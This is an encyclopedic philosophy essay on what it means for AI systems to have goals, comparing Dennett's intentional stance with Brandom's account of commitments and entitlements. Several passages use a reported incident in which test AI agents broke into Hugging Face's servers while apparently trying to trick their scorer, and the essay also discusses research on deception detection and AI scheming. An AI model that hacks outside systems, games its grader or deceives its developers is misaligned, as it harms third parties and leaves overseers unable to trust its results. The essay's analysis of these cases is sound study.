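# Intentional Stance and Normative Status Accounts of the Goals of AI Systems

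## What it means to say that an AI system has a goal

"The agent wanted to pass the test" is a goal attribution. The speaker credits a system with a goal and uses that goal to explain or predict what the system does. People have long talked this way about animals and chess computers, and engineers, security investigators and courts now talk this way about AI systems. Philosophers disagree about what would make such a sentence true. The candidates include a state inside the system, a pattern in its behavior, and a status it has among those who deal with it.

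*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, write that the agents with impossible tasks "had a common objective", which was to trick the program that scored them, and that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by" understanding how that program worked. Two readers could agree about everything the agents did and still disagree about whether the agents literally had an objective.

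### Intentionality, belief and desire

Wanting something is a case of what philosophers call intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, an entry for *The Oxford Companion to the Mind*, define it as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. Medieval scholastics coined the term from the Latin *intendo*, to point or aim at, and Franz Brentano revived it in the nineteenth century, claiming that all mental phenomena, and nothing else, have intentionality. This technical sense is wider than the everyday sense of "on purpose", since a belief about the weather has intentionality even though nobody holds it on purpose.

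A belief represents how things are and is true or false, while a desire represents how someone would like things to be and is satisfied or not. A goal is an outcome that a person or system acts to bring about, often through several steps. Beliefs and desires together explain action. For example, a woman walks to the kitchen because she wants coffee and believes there is some there. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) observes that if people produced the kind of text language models do, we would assume that they wanted to give cooperative answers and believed that their words did so. He then asks whether the same explanation fits the models.

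Some philosophers have proposed criteria for having such states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations and dispositions to act. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* gives a stricter list for belief: the candidate states should mostly be true, fit together, turn up across different subjects and help produce the system's output.

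Aboutness is an odd relation because its object need not exist, and the same is true of goals. One person can sit next to another only if both exist, but, as Dennett and Haugeland point out, someone can want a two-ton diamond though there has never been one. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked hard to deceive a scorer that would read the record of their actions, but on the investigators' understanding, OpenAI used no such scorer. The scorer's nonexistence does not rule out saying that the agents had their supposed aim of deceiving it.

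A state's content also determines which state it is. A belief that a frog is green cannot become a belief about a house, because that would be a different belief. Similarly, an agent that stops trying to pass a test and starts trying to find out how the scorer works has a new goal, even if it keeps typing the same commands.

Whether a claim about a goal is true can also depend on the words used to describe the goal. Cicero and Tully were the same man, but someone who doesn't know this may believe that Cicero denounced Catiline without believing that Tully did. Similarly, "the agent wanted to pass the test" does not entail "the agent wanted to deceive its developer", even if deceiving the developer was the only way to pass, so the second claim needs its own evidence.

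The logician W. V. O. Quine concluded from these irregularities that theories that rely on belief and desire are incoherent. Dennett and Haugeland answer that the alternatives have done badly at explaining intelligent behaviour, and that their proponents tend to reintroduce the mental terms they meant to avoid, for instance by defining a stimulus as the "perceived" stimulus. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares work on AI "scheming" with the earlier search for language in apes, takes a milder position than Quine. It advises AI researchers that mentalistic words are hard to avoid and often reasonable, but that using them commits the researcher to further claims. For example, calling a system deceptive implies that it privately keeps an accurate picture of the facts while it misleads someone else about them.

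### Original and derivative intentionality

The printed sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" is about Napoleon because people who have heard of him use those marks in a language. Its intentionality, or aboutness, is derivative because it comes from something that already has intentionality. Original intentionality does not come from something else that has it. On the traditional picture, minds have original intentionality, and everything that people write, draw or build has derivative intentionality.

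The 1987 text applies the distinction to machines. If someone put the whole content of an encyclopedia into a computer and turned the index into a question-answering program, naive users might think they were talking to somebody. On the traditional view, the program is still a tool, and its only goal, answering correctly, is artificial and derived. A chess computer likewise has the derived goal of beating its opponent.

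A drinks machine illustrates what "derived" means. A machine built to take American quarters enters a certain internal state whenever it accepts a coin. If it is moved to Panama, it enters the same state for older quarter-balboa coins, which had the same weight and dimensions. If its new owner chose it to take quarter-balboas, accepting one is now correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, the reverse of what held in the United States. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so its states are correct or mistaken only relative to what people use it for.

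Philosophers disagree about whether the distinction is useful. In the first-person part of the text, Dennett denies that human minds differ from the drinks machine in this respect. He thinks a shopping list held in memory has exactly the same status as one on paper. He counted Haugeland among his allies at that time, but Haugeland's later work gives original intentionality a much larger role.

Language models make the question harder because they produce sentences that nobody wrote before. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) partly defend a view they call bibliotechnism, on which models resemble photocopiers or printing presses and even their new text inherits its meaning from human text. They also argue that cases in which models seem to refer to things in a new way pose a difficulty for this view. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*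 proposes instead that the output derives its meaning from the intentions behind the system's design. Both are theories of what the words mean, and they don't settle what goals, if any, the system has. The words "I will pass this test" could be meaningful even if the system that produced them had no goal of its own, just as they would be meaningful in a novel.

### Training objective, assigned task and attributed goal

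A language model is a mathematical function, usually with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first adjust the numbers so that the model gives a high probability to the token that came next in a very large body of text. They usually then train it further by scoring its answers or its attempts at tasks and adjusting the numbers toward higher scores. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

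A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out tasks in several steps. The model writes a command, other software executes it and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Some designs also store plans and memories in ordinary English. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) relies heavily on this when it argues that such agents can have both beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories. It admits an exception for psychofunctionalism, whose supporters may find the internal workings of these systems too unlike those of a human being.

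People use "goal" for at least three things in connection with a system of this kind, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

One thing that might be called an AI system's goal is its training objective, the quantity that the training procedure pushes up or down. In the initial stage this is, roughly, the probability that the model gives to the correct next token; later it may be a score on tasks. The objective is a fact about the procedure and does not settle what the resulting system will pursue. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a scenario about future AI development, sets out several possibilities for an imagined system called Agent-3. Training might leave it with the goal of scoring highly, or with goals that coincided with high scores during training but diverge from them in new settings. A related dispute concerns what present models do. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token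 Predictors* (2024) accepts that the objective makes "next-token predictor" a correct description of a language model, but denies that the description is complete. It argues that preferring "next-token predictor" to "number cruncher" already means choosing a higher level of description, and that similar reasons favour moving to a still higher one.

An AI system's assigned task is the one set out in its instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were given exercises from a benchmark named ExploitGym. Each exercise required breaking into a target program through one specified vulnerability, and the agents were warned that any other route would count as a failure.

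The attributed goal is the aim that an observer ascribes to the system based on its behaviour. Wijk and colleagues ascribed to the agents the aim of making the scorer accept illegitimate solutions, which the instructions did not ask for. They based this attribution on what the agents did and wrote, and did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

It can be hard to infer a system's goals from its behaviour. An agent that keeps failing at something may have the goal but lack the ability, a difficulty that *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises for purely behavioural tests. For example, a beginner who loses every game of chess can still want to win. Good behaviour is also ambiguous, because a system with unwanted goals might behave well for as long as that was useful to it.

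The content of a goal may be unclear even when the conduct is clear. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese. They ask whether the mouse wants cheese if it wants some tomorrow, or if it wants cheese with olives but never cheese alone. They conclude that goal-directedness, the degree to which pursuit of a goal explains a system's behaviour, has no objective measure. Saying that an agent "wanted to pass the test" is similarly imprecise. It could mean that the agent wanted to get a high score, to win the scorer's approval, or to do the exercise properly, and these goals would lead to different behaviour as soon as cheating became possible.

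### Three answers

The philosophical dispute is mostly about the attributed goal and what it takes for the attribution to be true.

Daniel Dennett holds that a system has goals if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. He calls this strategy the "intentional stance". On this view, "The agent wanted to pass the test" is true if observers can predict what the agent will do by assuming that it has this desire and suitable beliefs.

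The philosopher Robert Brandom starts from commitments, which exist only among beings who hold one another to them. Promises are the familiar example, but Brandom also counts claims and plans of action. In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, he says that the rationality distinctive of creatures like us consists in taking part in a social game of offering and assessing reasons. An agent has a goal in this full sense only if it has committed itself to a course of action, so that others are entitled to ask for its reasons and to object if it backs out.

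In his later work, Haugeland holds that a system has original intentionality only if it can take responsibility for getting things right. It must be able to check its results against the things they are about, and act when the two do not match. Without that capacity, it can have goals only in the derivative sense.

### Prediction and accountability

How philosophers define what it means for an AI system to have a goal affects what engineers can do with a goal attribution. If the attribution is a tool for prediction, it should predict behaviour in situations that nobody has yet observed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and, once outside, plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may merely have learned that whining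 gets the door opened. One way to tell is to watch the dog when its owner is visibly sceptical. If it carries on regardless, it is probably following a habit.

Smith and colleagues, three researchers at Google DeepMind, have a practical reason to care about this. Testing a detector for strategic deception in AI systems requires examples already labelled "deceptive" or "honest", and those labels require claims about a model's beliefs and goals. The researchers think such claims are difficult to make at best, and for current language models possibly underdetermined, meaning that the facts might not favour one attribution over another. In that case, collecting more transcripts would not by itself supply the missing labels.

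Accountability depends on normative status, which consists in what someone ought to do or may do. Brandom's account addresses this kind of status. An accurate forecast that an agent will cheat doesn't establish whether the agent or the company that ran it has broken an obligation, or who must put things right. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong were already praising and blaming those involved. One wanted the name of an agent that had refused to join the attack, so that "virtuous agents" would be honoured and remembered. Another criticised only OpenAI, for the restrictive terms it had set for the investigators' access.

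## The thermostat and the chess computer: Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett's account began with the problem of how someone playing chess against a computer can predict its next move. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways to do this, which he called stances. He called anything an "intentional system" if people can at least sometimes explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it.

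### One move, predicted three ways

Suppose the computer could capture its opponent's knight, but would lose a rook a few moves later if it did. Will it take the knight?

To predict the computer's move from the physical stance, the opponent needs the machine's exact physical state and the laws of nature. She would trace the electrical effects of her last move through every component until the machine printed its reply. This is possible in principle, but there are too many variables for anyone to do it in practice, and Dennett calls the attempt "pointless and herculean". People mostly reserve the physical stance for breakdowns. If the computer is full of flood water, knowing chess or the program doesn't help predict what it will do.

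From the design stance, the opponent predicts the computer's move from its program. She ignores the machine's materials and follows the instructions step by step to see whether they lead to the capture. She could do this at the level of switches, or of the larger parts of the program that generate strategies and test their consequences. Her prediction will be correct unless something malfunctions. This takes far less work than predicting the move from physics, but Dennett noted that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

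To predict the computer's move from the intentional stance, she needs to know the rules, the position on the board and roughly what the computer's goals are (checkmate, winning pieces, protecting its own). She also needs enough skill to work out which move serves those goals best. She does not need to know the wiring or the program. A rook is worth more than a knight, so a good player would leave the knight alone, and she predicts that the computer will too. This method is faster, but it requires her to assume that the machine is well designed, as well as that it is working properly. A program that looked only two moves ahead might take the knight and prove her wrong. She may also go wrong if she is the weaker player, or if she misjudges what information the computer has, such as whether it has a record of her weaknesses.

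Often no single move stands out, but the intentional stance still helps. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that a typical position allows a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. The player can also switch stances. She can treat the computer as a rational opponent during the game, study its program to improve it, and test its circuits when it fails. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) ranks the physical stance above the design stance, and the design stance above the intentional one, when their predictions conflict. He adds that the extra computation the higher-ranked stances require is usually impractical.

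### The beliefs and desires a system ought to have

The game of chess determines the computer's goals, but a predictor has to work out the goals of people and animals. *True Believers* gives rules for doing this. The fundamental rule is to attribute to the system the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and interests, and then to predict that it will act to satisfy those desires in light of those beliefs. This "ought" concerns rationality rather than obligation, so saying that a mouse ought to notice a cat does not mean that it has a duty to.

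The more specific rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths relevant to the system's interests that its experience so far has made available. Someone in a room could work out the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers, but he normally has no belief about it because he doesn't care. But few people will accept "I didn't know the gun was loaded" from a man who watched someone load it.

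If we follow the rule, we attribute slightly too many beliefs to people, since they forget things, and no false ones. Dennett holds that a false belief needs a special history, made up mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool is right about being in a bar, about where the stool is, and about seeming to see a snake. Anyone who says the agents in the Hugging Face incident had a false belief about their scorer needs to give a similar history of how they acquired it.

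The predictor starts by attributing familiar desires, including those for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. She then adds desires for whatever the system believes is good for it, or is the best means to something else it wants. Language makes much more specific attributions possible. Nobody could attribute to a creature without language a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. But language also forces people to express their desires more precisely than they hold them. In Dennett's example, a customer asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Dennett warns that this forced precision can make beliefs and desires in general look like sentences stored in the head. Anyone who infers a language-model agent's goals directly from its written plans runs the same risk.

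The intentional stance depends on an assumption of rationality. The predictor starts by assuming that the system believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself, then lowers this estimate as the evidence requires. *Intentional Systems* explains why this assumption is necessary with the example of a mouse that sees a cat to the left and cheese to the right. We expect the mouse to go right. This prediction assumes that if the mouse believes "there is a cat to the left" and "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left", it will conclude that it had better not go left. If it could hold both beliefs and go left anyway, knowing its beliefs would not help us predict what it would do.

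Dennett thinks we can usually assume that living things are rational, because natural selection has shaped them to respond suitably to their surroundings. He also accepts that a theory that assumes rationality can't explain it. For example, a scientist who says that one part of the brain sends another a "message" has assumed a recipient intelligent enough to understand it. Dennett compares this to taking out a loan, which she repays by describing a mechanism that does the recipient's job without any intelligence.

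### Why the thermostat counts

The strategy works, at least a little, on some odd things. Dennett's examples include clams, thermostats, apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground, and that you could protect a pump by making another path more obvious to it.

Dennett rejects the distinction between things that really have beliefs and things that people merely treat as if they did. In 1971 he argued that it makes no difference to prediction, because the chess player makes the same prediction whether she speaks of the computer's beliefs and desires or of its stored information and goal specifications. By 1981 he was making a stronger claim. He says that being a true believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably,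 and that a system has a particular belief just when that belief appears in the most predictive interpretation of it.

According to Dennett, people first find that the intentional strategy works on a system, and then interpret some of its internal states as representations because of the part those states play in regulating its behaviour. Sorting the cases by first looking for representations inside the system would reverse this order.

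Dennett excludes objects such as a lectern because attributing beliefs and desires to them adds no predictive power. A lectern might seem to qualify, since it behaves exactly as it would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. But everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and the belief and desire were chosen to fit that.

The thermostat is a slightly better candidate for having beliefs. Nothing in it concerns heat in particular, though, because the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently. Granting it even half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, therefore overstates the case. At most, one can say that it believes something is too far one way or the other and acts to correct it.

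Dennett then asks what must be added to the thermostat for its beliefs to be about temperature. He gives it an eye that can recognise shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also has it choose the boiler fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs that the same internal organisation could do. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle, and people can say that the device has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it heats.

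The drinks machine could move to Panama without any change inside it, so by this measure it is close to the simple thermostat. A richly connected system would detect the move and adjust to it. Dennett sees only differences of degree between a thermostat and a person, but he thinks they are so large that understanding a thermostat's insides tells us very little about a person's. His apparently shallow test therefore constrains what is inside a believer, since a simple mechanism could not produce behaviour as varied and adaptable as a person's.

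### What the Martians would miss

If having beliefs depends on how well a strategy predicts, it may seem to depend on who is predicting. An engineer who fully understands the thermostat can predict what it will do without attributing beliefs to it. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who understood humans as fully as that engineer understands the thermostat. They could forecast the closing Dow Jones average days ahead by tracking every particle on Wall Street, without treating anyone as a believer. The example raises the question of whether humans have beliefs only for observers as limited as themselves.

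Dennett answers that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter. Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict exactly how his fingers will move on the telephone and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or another broker could have placed it, and the market would have carried on the same way. Martians who don't see this have missed something real about what they are observing.

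He also imagines a contest in which the Martian and a human predict what will happen next. Mrs. Gardner answers the telephone, repeats that her caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks the caller to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating events such as the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. Without the concept of a plan, the human's success would seem like magic to him.

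Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes against someone already treats that opponent as a rational agent. He concludes that beings who communicate and make predictions can't avoid taking the intentional stance toward themselves, even if they fail to take it toward humans.

A thought experiment in the 1971 paper illustrates a similar point more simply. Suppose a trainer has taught a mouse to take four steps forward and press a bar with its nose, and then moves the bar an inch further away. A law about the mouse's bodily movements implies that it will take four steps and jab its nose at the air. Anyone who thinks the mouse wants food and believes pressing the bar will deliver it expects it to take a fifth step.

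*Real Patterns* gives a more exact account of what the Martians overlook. Dennett prints frames of 900 dots, ten rows of ninety, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to make a row of bars. He then adds varying amounts of random noise. Stating the colour of every dot takes 900 bits for any frame. For a frame with little noise, stating the rule and listing the dots that break it takes far fewer. Dennett borrows his test from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defines a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. On this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot copy, even if nobody ever thinks of that description.

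Counting bits shows how much noise a pattern can tolerate. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so nine exceptions add only about ninety bits to the rule. Listing exceptions one at a time stops saving bits once about ninety dots are wrong, because the list is then as long as the 900 bits needed to record every dot. A better code can still describe the image in roughly 730 bits when a random quarter of the dots are wrong. When a random half are wrong, no code saves bits on average, and the bars have disappeared.

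Attributing beliefs and desires to a system compresses its behaviour in the same way, but introduces some errors. Dennett's most extreme example comes from the Game of Life, a computer simulation in which every square of a grid is on or off and a single rule, based on how many neighbouring squares are on, determines its next state. Programmers could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of these squares. An observer who knew only the rule could predict the computer's behaviour perfectly, but would have to calculate trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who recognised it as a chess player could predict its likely move by working out the best one.

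The objective part of Dennett's view is thus a claim about compression, and AI researchers have since tried to turn related ideas into formulas. Philosophers disagree about how real this makes the patterns. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds Dennett's commitment to realism unclear and proposes a stricter test, under which a physical system properly contains a pattern only if a short program can interpret the system as having it. Haugeland objects that Dennett says too little about the standards involved in recognising a pattern. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought Dennett asked too little of science. In his 1988 notes on Dennett's *The Intentional Stance*, he pointed out that someone could predict the planets' paths perfectly and indefinitely and still not know that energy and momentum are conserved.

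### Two interpreters of Ella

The same behaviour may contain more than one pattern if a pattern only has to improve on copying. Dennett imagines two interpreters, Brown and Jones, who bet on what Ella will do. They broadly agree about her beliefs and desires but differ in detail. Each wins some bets that the other loses, and neither can find any regularity in his losses that would help him do better.

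Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, Jones predicts that she won't, and she does. Dennett argues that this need not make Brown's interpretation the better one. Jones can attribute his failed prediction to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. In her last moments the evidence would certainly favor Brown, but to predict her suicide much earlier, someone would have had to abandon the intentional stance and study her workings in detail. Dennett concludes that there could be two equally real patterns, with no deeper fact that determines which one truly describes what Ella believed and wanted.

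The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which describe one temperature in two ways. Dennett thinks this comparison makes the disagreement look too harmless, because Brown and Jones make conflicting forecasts, which never happens when people merely use different temperature scales.

Dennett rejects an interpretation if its defender can save it only with wilder and wilder stories, such as that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. In *True Believers* he had also called the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations of a human being practically negligible. He credited McCarthy with a comparison to codebreaking, where two unrelated decipherings are less likely to both fit a longer coded text. Brown and Jones avoid this difficulty because they agree about most of what Ella thinks. Their case is still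 a stipulation, and many real disputes of this kind would end when one interpretation fit new behaviour better. But it shows how Smith and colleagues could be right that the facts sometimes don't favour one account of a language model's goals. A short transcript, like a short coded text, leaves more room for rival interpretations.

Brandom raises a different worry about Brown and Jones, which is that an account of this kind takes the interpreters' own beliefs and goals for granted.

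### Mistakes and the norm of rationality

Ordinary talk of beliefs easily accommodates people's mistakes, but the philosopher Stephen Stich thinks that Dennett's version can't. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s that he later reprinted, Stich (2011) describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little in change. The customer assumes that the boy is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. Stich argues that if believers are by definition ideally rational, no one can consistently describe the boy as a believer who is bad at sums.

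His case of Oscar shows how this would affect blame. Oscar is a safety engineer who failed to prevent an explosion. His data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a danger sign, but nobody could have known about the entailment at the time, because a mathematician proved the necessary theorem six months after the accident. Oscar has an excellent excuse, but it depends on the fact that he didn't believe something his other beliefs entailed. Dennett says a predictor need only assume that a system is rational enough to draw the implications that matter to its immediate situation. That doesn't obviously help with Oscar, since the equation mattered a great deal to his situation.

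Dennett anticipated the general problem in 1971. He agrees that nobody is perfectly rational, but he refuses to write a permitted level of error into the concept of belief. If a population of poor chess players made, on average, three illegal moves per game without noticing, we would say that they play chess and break its rules, not that they play a variant that allows three illegal moves. In the same way, a man who won't accept what follows from his own claims is open to criticism, and can't defend himself by citing a rule that excuses him. Dennett says that to explain the failure itself, we have to describe how the man works instead of what he believes.

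The 1981 paper adds that in such cases there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs a person has. In a 1980 reply to Stich, Dennett argued that the evidence for one of two contradictory beliefs is also the best evidence against the other.

Stich accepts this only for blatant failures. Otto, another employee at Oscar's factory, has to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. If he says that he knew the rule, saw the light and was paying attention, but that evacuating never occurred to him, people will suspect a hidden motive, because they can't imagine making that mistake. A slip in arithmetic is different, because everyone has made one. Stich seems right about how people talk. Dennett can reply that "bad at sums" describes how the boy's mind works, and so belongs to the design stance. But then ordinary explanations of behaviour mix the two stances much more than his chess examples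 suggest.

Stich also attacks the appeal to evolution. Natural selection favours useful beliefs, and false ones can be useful. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids everything similar may form many false beliefs about which foods are poisonous, and live longer as a result. Even if selection did favour ways of thinking that usually produce true beliefs in an animal's natural surroundings, it wouldn't follow that they were rational.

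If evolution can't guarantee that creatures are rational, why should we assume that they are when we attribute beliefs and desires to them? Dennett's 1987 book *The Intentional Stance* contrasts two principles for making these attributions. The normative principle attributes the beliefs and desires a creature ought to have in its circumstances, while the projective principle attributes those the interpreter would have in its place. In *Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore deny that attribution is intrinsically normative. They are responding to what Dennett took to be an emerging consensus in the philosophy of mind that there are, strictly speaking, no beliefs or desires, that talk of them is indispensable in practice, and that all such talk contains an element of interpretation.

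One can deny that rationality defines belief and still assume it when working out what someone believes. Doctors expect to find a patient's heart on the left, and they are nearly always right, but being on the left isn't what makes something a heart. Similarly, believers could usually be rational, which would help others guess what they think, without rationality being what makes them believers. Something else would then have to determine what a person believes. For Fodor, it is structures in the brain that encode beliefs much as sentences do, and the pattern in a person's behaviour is evidence of those structures. Dennett expected in 1981 that some loose version of this hypothesis would turn out to be true, but he denied that the reality of the behavioural pattern depended on it.

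## Two speakers tracking each other's claims: Brandom's normative statuses

Brandom begins with the responsibility that people take on when they speak. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he treats conversation as a game in which every player keeps score of every other player's normative statuses. The two basic statuses are commitment, which is being bound to a claim or a course of action, and entitlement, which is having the right to it. Brandom credits the underlying idea to Kant, whom he reads as holding that judgements and actions differ from the responses of merely natural creatures because we are responsible for them, and others can always ask what entitles us to them. He also gives this reading in *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*.

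In the first chapter of the book, Brandom argues that the most basic norms of such a game are implicit in practice, in the way people treat what others do as right or wrong. The norms can't all be written rules, because if applying a rule correctly always took a further rule, nobody could ever apply one. They can't be mere regularities in behaviour either, because any stretch of behaviour fits many different regularities, including some that would make an obvious mistake count as correct.

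### A bear in the valley

Suppose two hikers, Ana and Ben, see a dark shape across a meadow, and Ana says that a bear is approaching. Ben now has to update his record of her. MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, describes such a record as a list of the claims a speaker is committed to, with a star beside each one she is also entitled to.

Ben's list of Ana's commitments contains more than she said. He thinks that anyone committed to "a bear is approaching" is also committed to "an animal is approaching". Brandom calls this kind of inference commitment-preserving. Ben also believes that the bears in this valley are a protected species, so he records Ana as committed to "a protected animal is approaching", although she has never heard that the bears are protected.

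Next, Ben decides where to put the stars. A speaker normally counts as entitled to a claim until someone challenges it, and Ben has a further reason to trust Ana because he thinks she is good at recognising bears. He can treat her as entitled to the claim because he considers her reliable, even if she doesn't know that she is. Her entitlement also extends to claims that her statement supports without guaranteeing, such as that the hikers are in danger. She may claim this too, but she isn't committed to it, since there could be a fence between the hikers and the bear.

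Ana also may no longer make certain other claims. Two claims are incompatible, in Brandom's sense, if commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other. "The animal approaching is a cow" is incompatible with what Ana said. If she said it without first withdrawing her claim about the bear, Ben would list her as committed to both claims and entitled to neither.

Ben then looks through his binoculars and says the animal is a cow. This challenges Ana's claim because the two are incompatible. In Ben's record, Ana is still committed to the claim that a bear is approaching, but she loses her entitlement to it and to whatever depended on it. He still trusts her to tell an animal from a bush, so she keeps her entitlement to "an animal is approaching". Ana, however, thinks Ben's binoculars have fogged up. Only an appropriate challenge removes an entitlement, and she doesn't think he is entitled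 to this one, so she leaves her record of herself unchanged.

The table shows Ana's standing as each of them records it.

| Claim | Ben's record before the challenge | Ana's record before the challenge | Ben's record afterwards | Ana's record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bear is approaching | Committed, entitled | Committed, entitled | Committed, not entitled | Committed, entitled |
| An animal is approaching | Committed, entitled | Committed, entitled | Committed, entitled | Committed, entitled |
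| A protected animal is approaching | Committed, entitled | No entry | Committed, not entitled | No entry |
| We are in danger | Entitled, not committed | Entitled, not committed | Not entitled | Entitled, not committed |
| The animal is a cow | Not entitled | Not entitled | Not entitled | Not entitled |

Ana also keeps a record of Ben, in which he is now committed to the claim that the animal is a cow but not entitled to it. To regain her own entitlement in Ben's record, she can give a reason, such as that the animal has just reared up and has a hump over its shoulders. She can also defer to someone else, such as a ranger who warned her about the bear that morning. Or she can withdraw the claim, which removes the commitment and its consequences from his record of her.

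If Ben is convinced, he has to withdraw his own claim about the cow. He may then say that Ana knew a bear was approaching. On Brandom's account, in saying this he attributes to her a commitment and an entitlement to it, and undertakes the same commitment himself.

### How attitudes create statuses

Commitments and entitlements are statuses. Ana and Ben adopt normative attitudes by treating each other, and themselves, as having these statuses. Ana undertakes a commitment and Ben attributes it to her. Brandom explains the statuses in terms of the attitudes, and undertaking in terms of attributing. Undertaking a commitment means doing something that entitles others to attribute it to you. In the simplest case, attributing a commitment means being willing to punish someone who doesn't live up to it. The punishment might be a beating, or it might only change the person's standing in the game,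 as when villagers stop believing a boy who has cried wolf too often.

Commitments would not exist if nobody had ever treated anyone as bound by what they said. Brandom compares them to balls and strikes in baseball, which exist only because people keep score.

But Ana can't decide what her claim commits her to. Brandom's example is the eighteenth-century recruit who took "the queen's shilling". Accepting the coin from a recruiting officer counted as enlisting, even if the man took it in a tavern without understanding this. Similarly, Ana chose to say that a bear was approaching, but she didn't choose what follows from it. She is committed to there being an animal in the meadow even if she insists she isn't.

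Ben's record can be wrong too. If the bears lost their legal protection last year, he was wrong to list Ana as committed to the claim that a protected animal was approaching. He was wrong by his own standards, because he was trying to work out what really follows from her claim. Each player distinguishes what the others acknowledge from what they are really committed to, but does so from his or her own point of view, and no official scorer settles their disagreements. Whether a whole community can be wrong about a standing that it confers itself is a further question, which matters when people argue about who must honour a chatbot's promise.

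### Opening an umbrella

Brandom extends the account to action by adding commitments to do things, which he calls practical commitments. Acknowledging a commitment to a claim corresponds to having a belief, and acknowledging a practical commitment corresponds to having an intention. Suppose it starts to rain on Ana and she reasons, "Only opening my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open my umbrella." She uses "shall" to acknowledge a commitment to act. If she said "I will open my umbrella," she would, in Brandom's usage, only be predicting that she will open it.

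*Action Norms and Practical Reasoning* distinguishes this commitment from a promise. Ana doesn't owe it to anyone in particular, and she can change her mind at any time, essentially without penalty. But while the commitment lasts, it affects what else she should do and believe. For example, she ought to take the umbrella out of her bag, and she can't consistently intend to keep both hands in her pockets.

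Brandom thinks that Ana's reasoning can be good without the added premise that she wants to stay dry. Many philosophers would say she needs that premise, because a belief about umbrellas gives nobody a reason to act without a desire. Brandom's main example of this view is Davidson. Brandom thinks the step from "it is raining" to "I shall open my umbrella" can be good as it stands, just as the step from "it is raining" to "the streets will be wet" is. He calls both material inferences, which are good because of what their words mean rather than because of their logical form. Similarly, people who infer that Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh from the fact that Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia don't need an extra premise about east and west.

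The inference would fail if Ana enjoyed getting wet, but Brandom argues that this doesn't make a desire to stay dry a hidden premise. In his example, a dry, well-made match will light if someone strikes it, but not if it is also in a very strong electromagnetic field. If it is in the field but inside a Faraday cage, which blocks such fields, it will light after all, unless someone has also pumped the oxygen out of the room. New information can therefore overturn a good inference and then restore it. It doesn't follow that everyone who expects a match to light has silently assumed that there is no electromagnetic field. Nobody could list all such assumptions in advance, and adding "other things being equal" only admits that there may be exceptions.

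According to Brandom, when people say that Ana wants to stay dry, they attribute to her the endorsement of a whole pattern of inferences, rather than a premise. Someone who thinks the umbrella inference is a good one for her will also think it good reasoning for her to step under an awning if nothing else would keep off the rain, or to stay in the car if that were the only dry place. Treating all these inferences as good ones for her already amounts to attributing a preference for staying dry, and the sentence "Ana wants to stay dry" makes that attribution explicit. Brandom compares it to an "if ... then" sentence, which lets people state that an inference is good when they could previously only make the inference.

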